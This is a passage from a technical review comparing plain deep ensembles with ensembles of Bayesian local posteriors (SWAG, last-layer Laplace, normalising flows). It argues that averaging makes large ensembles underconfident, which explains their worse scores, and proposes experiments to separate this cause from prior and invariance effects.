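| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Plain networks go from last place to first as the ensemble grows. With 5 members, they have already overtaken both Laplace methods and have the best average rank on ECE. They overtake SWAG between 5 and 10 members.

Ranks do not show how large the differences are, so the next table gives the log predictive density of ensembles of 20. The values for QM9 are positive because the density of a continuous quantity can exceed 1.

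| Setting | Plain | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | −0.139 | −0.134 | −0.143 | −0.146 | −0.148 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | −0.120 | −0.130 | −0.127 | −0.127 | −0.130 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.755 | −0.754 | −0.772 | −0.779 | −0.805 |
| SST-2 | −0.388 | −0.420 | −0.397 | −0.388 | −0.388 |
| QM9 | 3.356 | 3.424 | 3.382 | 3.355 | 3.390 |

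The plain ensemble beat all three local posteriors on images, tied with both Laplace methods on the film reviews, and lost to SWAG and the flow on the molecules. Its margins on images were small compared with the gain from ensembling. On CIFAR-100, going from one plain network to twenty raised the score from −1.022 to −0.755, and the worst local posterior reduced that gain by 0.05.

Two other Bayesian methods, IVON (a form of mean-field inference) and Monte Carlo dropout (which switches off random units at prediction time), also usually helped small ensembles and hurt large ones. Dropout still beat plain ensembles of 20 on SST-2 and QM9, which Jordahn and colleagues attribute to stronger regularisation during training. IVON failed to converge on QM9. Repeating part of the image experiments with batch normalisation did not change the conclusion.

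### What did not explain the loss

The scores of the ensembles of 20 Bayesian networks levelled off at about 200 samples. Sharing the samples evenly among the members was nearly always slightly better than drawing them at random.

Weighting the members equally does not explain the loss either. Jordahn and colleagues fitted each member's weight in the ensemble on validation data for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the fitted weights were almost exactly uniform, with an entropy at least 0.99997 of the maximum.

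Jordahn and colleagues tested smaller local posteriors by multiplying every member's covariance by a factor s between 0.001 and 1. At 0.001, SWAG is practically SWA and the Laplace approximation is practically the plain network. For SWAG and the last-layer Laplace approximation on both image data sets, a factor below 1 improved the score in every case except SWAG with five members on CIFAR-10. With ten SWAG members on CIFAR-10, an intermediate factor beat both the full covariance and the plain ensemble, but this advantage faded in larger ensembles. These scores are from test data, so a factor chosen on validation data might gain slightly less.

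The local posteriors are thus too wide for use in a large ensemble, although each had the width that suited it best alone.

### Unfamiliar inputs, and what they cost

Bayesian ensembles kept an advantage in detecting unfamiliar inputs. With few members, they had both a better AUROC and a better log predictive density than plain ensembles. With 10 or 20 members, their AUROC was still slightly better, but their log predictive density on familiar inputs was usually worse. The best local posterior for detection varied across data sets, and on QM9, ensembles of SWA networks, which have no local spread, beat SWAG ensembles.

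A last-layer Gaussian limits a network's confidence far from the training data. Without biases, a ReLU network's output grows in proportion to the input, so a plain classifier becomes almost certain about an image multiplied by a large number. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) proves that a Gaussian over the last layer keeps the confidence below a limit, and that the result carries over to ensembles. The limit exists because the standard deviation of the output grows as fast as its mean. With two classes, suppose the output has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, which gives a confidence of about 0.85. Multiplying the input by 10 gives mean 20 and standard deviation 10, and the confidence rises only to 0.96, while the plain network's confidence would exceed 0.99999999.

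SWAG needs far more storage and prediction time than a plain ensemble. Eschenhagen and colleagues measured 2,200 megabytes for five SWAG members with 40 snapshots each, compared with 55 for five plain networks and 58 for five last-layer Laplace approximations. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 114 seconds with SWAG, 3.8 with the plain networks and 4.0 with the Laplace approximations. The same 2,200 megabytes would hold 200 plain networks. Jordahn and colleagues therefore recommend the last-layer Laplace approximation to users who can store only a few networks, and plain ensembles to everyone else.

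### The earlier favourable results

Two earlier studies found that local posteriors improve ensembles. Wilson and Izmailov found that their MultiSWAG, an ensemble of SWAG posteriors, clearly beat deep ensembles on heavily corrupted images. MultiSWA, which uses only the centre of each posterior, also beat deep ensembles with the same amount of computation. Part of the gain therefore came from better centres, and Jordahn and colleagues suspect the same of their own SWAG results.

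Eschenhagen and colleagues applied the last-layer Laplace approximation to ensembles of five networks, or three on ImageNet. On corrupted CIFAR-10, their method had the best log predictive density and ECE at every corruption strength. It separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 96.2%, against 95.4% for the plain ensemble. On ImageNet the two had similar log predictive densities, but the plain ensemble was better calibrated when the corruption was mild. Eschenhagen and colleagues suspect that their own ensemble had become underconfident.

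Their CIFAR-10 figures support the suspicion. The Laplace ensemble averaged 93.8% confidence on ordinary test images, below the 94.8% accuracy of a single network, and ensembles are usually more accurate than their members. They chose the smallest prior precision, and hence the widest posterior, that kept average confidence on validation images above 94%. They drew those validation images from the test set, which makes the comparison slightly too favourable.

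These results are compatible with those of Jordahn and colleagues because the ensembles were small and the clearest gains came on corrupted or unfamiliar images, where networks tend to be overconfident and extra uncertainty helps.

### Averaging lowers confidence

Extra uncertainty hurts a model that is already underconfident, and averaging can make an ensemble underconfident even if no member is. For any input, let pₖ(c) be the probability that member k gives to class c. Then

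max over c of (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(c) ≤ (1/K) Σₖ [max over c of pₖ(c)]

An ensemble's top probability is at most the average of its members' top probabilities, and the two are equal only if all members share a top class. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that if every member's average confidence equals its accuracy, and the same is true of the ensemble, then the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. Since ensembles usually are more accurate, calibrated members normally produce an underconfident ensemble.

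Suppose three classifiers each choose between two classes, always give their choice a probability of 0.8, and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they all agree on 52% of inputs and split two to one on the other 48%. Averaging their probabilities gives the majority's choice 0.8 when they agree and 0.6 when they split. The ensemble has an average confidence of 0.70 but is right 90% of the time. Real networks share many errors, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is usually smaller.

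Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured the effect of temperature scaling with the full CIFAR-100 training set. They applied it either to each network before averaging or once to the averaged prediction.

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each rescaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
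| Ensemble of the rescaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble rescaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members improved each of them but worsened their ensemble. Averaging first and calibrating afterwards gave the best result. In the experiments of Wu and Gales, the best temperature for an ensemble was also consistently lower than the best one for its members, so the members should be somewhat overconfident. Applying a temperature to each member or to the average made little difference, provided that it was fitted to the ensemble's predictions. For ten wide residual networks on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.019 when they scaled the members and 0.018 when they scaled the average, against 0.032 without scaling.

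For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery derived how much confidence an ensemble loses. Their measure is the squared error of the predicted probability minus the squared error that the model itself expects, so it is negative for an underconfident model. The ensemble's value equals the average of its members' values minus

(1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

where pᵢ is member i's probability for one of the classes. If the members come from independent training runs and their probabilities have variance v around the mean prediction, this penalty is on average 2v(1 − 1/K). An ensemble of 2 incurs half of the largest possible penalty, one of 5 incurs 80% and one of 20 incurs 95%.

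Their measurements follow this pattern. With networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ECE was 0.073 for one network and 0.124, 0.134 and 0.139 for ensembles of 4, 8 and 15. Adding a penalty of 0.070 × (1 − 1/K) to the single network's ECE, where K is the ensemble size, would give 0.126, 0.134 and 0.138. ECE is a different measure from theirs, so the close match is only suggestive. The individual networks were already underconfident because of an augmentation method that blends pairs of images, so averaging made their calibration worse.

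The same holds when each ensemble member is an average. Rahaman and Thiery trained SWAG models with this augmentation on full data sets, and the ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.033 for single models to 0.055 for the ensemble. They also suggest that a related mechanism contributes to the cold posterior effect, since averaging over posterior samples lowers confidence and cooling raises it.

### How much of the gap this accounts for

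Jordahn and colleagues mention underconfidence as a possible problem but do not test it. Their CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation well. In the table, the shortfall is the difference in log predictive density from the plain ensemble of 20.

| Method | ECE of one member | ECE of 20 members | Measured shortfall | Shortfall expected from ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.066 | 0.049 | – | – |
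| SWA | 0.058 | 0.050 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.025 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| SWAG | 0.020 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Laplace with flow | 0.013 | 0.103 | 0.050 | 0.045 |

Methods with better calibrated single members had worse calibrated ensembles, apart from one near tie. All five ensembles had an accuracy between 79.1% and 79.4%, so the differences in score must come almost entirely from the predicted probabilities rather than the chosen labels.

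The last column uses the rough rule that, near the best temperature, the extra loss from a wrong temperature grows with the square of the error. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiment, the loss was 0.089 higher at an ECE of 0.132 than at an ECE of 0.034, which gives an extra loss of about 5.5 × ECE². The rule also gives 0.013 for their unscaled ensemble, where they measured 0.012. Applied to the ensembles of Jordahn and colleagues, it reproduces nearly the whole shortfall. The two studies used different networks, and the rule treats all of the ECE as underconfidence, so this result shows that underconfidence is large enough to explain the shortfall but doesn't prove that it is the cause.

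Underconfidence also explains the crossover. SWAG was ahead of the plain ensemble at two members and behind it at five. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of the plain ensemble fell from 0.066 with one network to 0.019 with two, then rose to 0.034 with five and 0.049 with twenty. A local posterior corrects the overconfidence of a single network, but averaging two networks already corrects most of it. In larger ensembles, any further spread makes the confidence too low.

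The last-layer Laplace approximation barely changed a single network on SST-2, where the ECE was 0.033 with or without it, and it barely changed the ensembles either. The QM9 results fit the explanation less well. Averaging also lowers confidence in regression, because the ensemble's error falls by the variance of the members' means and its predicted variance rises by the same amount. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) gives a proof. The plain ensemble's ECE on QM9 rose with size, from 0.051 to 0.134, but all the ensembles of 20 had nearly the same ECE. SWAG and the flow still had better log predictive densities than the plain ensemble, perhaps because their single members had smaller prediction errors than the plain networks.

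### Can the weight prior explain the gap?

Jordahn and colleagues did not test the weight prior either. Any test has to account for weight decay, which gives both kinds of ensemble the same prior during training. If this prior led training to poor functions, both ensembles would suffer, so the prior can explain the gap between them only through the spread that the local posteriors add.

This is possible for the last-layer Laplace approximation, because the prior sets the variance wherever the data barely constrain the weights. But the centre and the spread come from different priors. The centre comes from training with weight decay, which for the image networks corresponds to a prior precision of about 24, if the penalty applies to the average loss per image as usual. For the covariance, Jordahn and colleagues used whichever of 21 candidate values predicted best. Tuning can correct the prior's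 scale but not its shape. An isotropic prior gives the same variance to the weights of a feature that is active in every training image and to those of a feature that is almost never active. The weights of a rarely active feature keep the prior's spread, like those of the constant border pixels in handwritten digits. They add little uncertainty on familiar images and a lot on unfamiliar ones, so this fault could explain the better AUROC more easily than the worse score on ordinary test images.

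The normalising flow partly tests whether the Gaussian shape caused the loss. It starts from the Gaussian and moves towards the exact posterior of the last layer under the same kind of prior, so it should help if the shape was the cause. It did help single networks, raising the smaller network's score on CIFAR-10 from −0.208 to −0.199. In ensembles of 20, however, it did worse than the unrefined Gaussian on all three image settings, and longer flows did worse still. In a ranking of ten methods on ensembles of 20, flows with 1, 5, 10 and 30 transformations had average ranks of 5.2, 6.1, 6.7 and 7.1.

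When a better posterior approximation predicts worse, the cause could be the prior, the likelihood or the way the members are combined. The likelihood may be a cause here because training used flipped and cropped images, while the Laplace approximation and the flow used only the originals, so the members were not at a mode of the posterior being approximated. There is more direct evidence that the combination is a cause, since the flow's single members had the lowest ECE of all on CIFAR-100 and its ensemble had the highest.

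SWAG's covariance comes from the noise of small-batch training, not from an explicit prior. In a direction that leaves every training output unchanged, the data contribute neither gradient nor gradient noise, so the snapshots do not spread out to the width of the prior as a Laplace approximation does. Weight decay still acts on the snapshots, but it only pulls them towards zero. An unsuitable prior variance therefore cannot explain why SWAG loses in large ensembles. Sampling around the trained networks could still reveal poor functions that are probable under the prior but that training happens to miss. However, ensembles of sampled chains kept their lead over deep ensembles under the same kind of prior, which is evidence against this.

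### Is an ensemble a Bayesian network with a better prior?

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, give a different argument that priors matter. Their form of empirical Bayes picks the prior that gives the data the highest probability, p(D). With no restriction on the prior, the best choice puts all its probability on weight settings that maximise the likelihood. Because these settings all have the same likelihood, the posterior equals the prior. A deep ensemble whose members all reach the maximum likelihood is therefore an exact posterior under such a prior. *Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (2025) likewise attributes the main difference between deep ensembles and Bayesian networks to the weak priors of Bayesian networks.

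This makes ensembles formally Bayesian but does not explain why they predict well. A prior that puts all its probability on one trained network is as optimal as one that spreads it over twenty, yet twenty networks predict much better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not identify which of the optimal priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that a prior identical to its posterior may be too strong. The result also assumes that every ensemble member reaches the maximum likelihood, which weight decay and early stopping prevent in practice.

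### Can a lack of invariance explain the gap?

The underfitting of a Laplace approximation over all the weights cannot arise in the same way in the last layer, where the output is

f(x) = Wφ(x)

with W the last-layer weights and φ(x) the fixed features from the layers below. This is linear in W, so the network and its first-order approximation are identical. A change of W that leaves the training outputs the same to first order leaves them exactly the same, however large it is.

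Rescaling between layers can still matter. Suppose the layer below produces features c times as large and W is c times as small. The function is the same, but the curvature H with respect to W grows by c². With prior precision α, the variance of an output becomes

φᵀ(H + (α/c²) I)⁻¹φ

where φ and H are the values before rescaling. Rescaling by c therefore has the same effect as dividing the prior precision by c². Tuning α for each member undoes this exactly, if the grid of values is fine enough.

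Tuning a single precision cannot undo rescalings that differ between features. Suppose α = 1 and an input activates only one feature, with value 1. If the data give that feature's weight a curvature of 100, the output variance is 0.0099, and rescaling the feature by 3 or 1/3 changes it only to 0.0100 or 0.0092. If no training image activates the feature, the curvature is 0 and the variance is 1, and the same rescalings change it to 9 or 0.11. The lack of invariance therefore affects unfamiliar inputs far more than familiar ones, so it is a poor explanation for a lower score on ordinary test data. It could make the AUROC vary from member to member. Weight decay limits the problem because it favours one balance between the layers.

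For the larger CIFAR-10 network and the text network, Jordahn and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the curvature, which can inflate the predictive variance when many weights act together. This could bring back some of the errors of a full Laplace approximation, but there is little sign of that in the results. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer Laplace ensemble of 20 trailed the plain ensemble by 0.007 for both the larger network and the smaller one, which used the full curvature matrix.

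Eschenhagen and colleagues took the other shortcut, replacing sampling with a formula that shrinks each class's output according to its own variance. Adding the same number to every class's output does not change the probabilities, but variance from such shared shifts still lowers the confidence the formula produces. If two classes have mean outputs of 4 and 0, and each has a variance of 10 that comes entirely from shared shifts, sampling gives the first class a probability of 0.98 and the formula gives 0.86. This may have contributed to the low confidence of their ensembles.

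SWAG covers all the weights, so curved sets of equivalent weights can affect it. Its covariance is half the full covariance of the recent snapshots plus half a diagonal matrix of each weight's variance. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), if the snapshots vary only along the flat direction (1, −1), with variance v, then each weight has variance v/2. The diagonal half treats the two weights as independent, so SWAG has variance v/4 in the direction (1, 1), where the snapshots don't vary and the training output changes fastest. With v = 0.04 this is 0.01, about twice the Laplace approximation's variance of 1/201 in that direction in the earlier example.

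SWAG is not invariant to rescaling either. A gradient step changes the output 2.1 times as much at weights (2, 0.5) as at (1, 1), because the sum of squared weights is 4.25 instead of 2. The snapshots therefore spread differently even though both settings give the same function. Tuning the step size for each member can correct for the overall size of the change, but not for differences between parts of a network.

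A lack of invariance could therefore make SWAG's samples fit worse than its centre. Consistent with this, removing the spread (SWA) improved ensembles of 20 in three of the five settings. But among these settings, SWAG beat SWA for single networks on the two image data sets. This suggests that its samples did not fit badly, since underfitting would hurt a single network as much as an ensemble, unless the benefit of less confident predictions outweighed the harm.

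### Larger models

As networks grow, members of an ensemble disagree less, which changes how much averaging helps and how much local posteriors can add. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this for models that predict the next token. They split a model's avoidable loss into two parts. Pooling several models removes the first part, which they call the spread. The second remains after pooling because the members share the same errors, so their disagreement cannot reveal it.

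Both parts of the avoidable loss, the spread and the shared part, shrink as a power of the number of parameters N. In the public model families, the spread fell as N to a power between −0.12 and −0.20, and the shared part fell faster, so ensembles reveal a growing share of the avoidable loss as it shrinks. For one family the exponents were −0.162 and −0.240. Making those models ten times larger would multiply the spread by 0.69 and the shared part by 0.58. If the spread had been 20% of the avoidable loss, it would become 23%.

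Their analysis also measures an average's underconfidence by how much its entropy exceeds its loss. When the members are fully calibrated, their average loss equals their average entropy. Averaging their probabilities lowers the loss by the spread and raises the entropy by the members' disagreement, so the entropy of the average exceeds its loss by the sum of the two. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the language models they tested were already close to calibrated, so plain averages of them should be slightly underconfident, by an amount that shrinks as model size increases.

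Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained models that shared the first part of their training and then branched. The later the models branched, the less they disagreed, again following a power law. They infer that SWAG and other methods that explore around one trained network capture much less diversity than independent training. This would explain why local posteriors add little to a large ensemble, but not why they make its predictions worse.

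Similar evidence comes from models that learn from many synthetic data tables and then predict on a new table without further training. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), averaging over an IVON posterior improved on the network at the posterior's centre by 0.2% to 2.5%, with smaller gains for larger networks. Deep ensembles improved on their average member at every network size, and on tables of 1,000 rows an ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next larger size.

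### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Jordahn and colleagues have released their trained networks, so one could test for underconfidence without new training by averaging each ensemble's predictions, fitting a single temperature on validation data and comparing the scores again. If the Bayesian ensembles then matched the plain ones, the local posteriors would have hurt the original scores by making the combined predictions underconfident, not by giving worse functions. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 study by Ashukha and others, which found that common uncertainty scores overstate the benefits of ensembles unless one controls for calibration in this way.

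The table lists further experiments and the result that would point to each cause.

| Experiment | Result to look for | Cause it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the prior variance or step size by the score of the whole ensemble | The best spread shrinks as members are added, and the loss disappears | Underconfidence from averaging |
| Rescale the layers of trained networks without changing their functions, then refit the local posteriors | The scores change by about as much as the gap | Lack of invariance |
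| Replace the local posteriors with invariant ones that have the same average predictive variance | The loss disappears | Lack of invariance |
| Replace the isotropic Gaussian with a prior on functions, and retrain the plain members with the matching penalty | The Bayesian ensembles gain more than the plain ones | Weight prior |
| Repeat the study without data augmentation | The loss shrinks | Likelihood |

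Eschenhagen and colleagues chose one prior precision for all ensemble members, but they selected it using a threshold on average confidence set slightly below the accuracy of a single network, which makes an accurate ensemble underconfident. The ensemble's log predictive density on validation data would be a better criterion for joint tuning.

The rescaling experiment requires little computation and measures the lack of invariance directly. The gap on CIFAR-100 was 0.017 to 0.050, so if rescaling caused changes of only 0.001, that would rule out lack of invariance as the cause for that data set. An experiment with invariant posteriors is harder to interpret because the diffusion sampler and the null-space projection described earlier also change how much the members vary, and a narrower posterior would help a large ensemble whether or not it was invariant. The null-space projection is still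 useful to test because it adds almost no variance on the training inputs. If it kept the better AUROC without lowering the score on familiar data, users would not have to choose between the two.

Changing the prior without retraining the plain members would give the two ensembles different centres, so comparing them would mix the prior's effect on training with its effect on the spread. Testing each prior with both joint and separate tuning, at 2 and at 20 members, would also show whether a better prior still helps once the ensemble has the right confidence.
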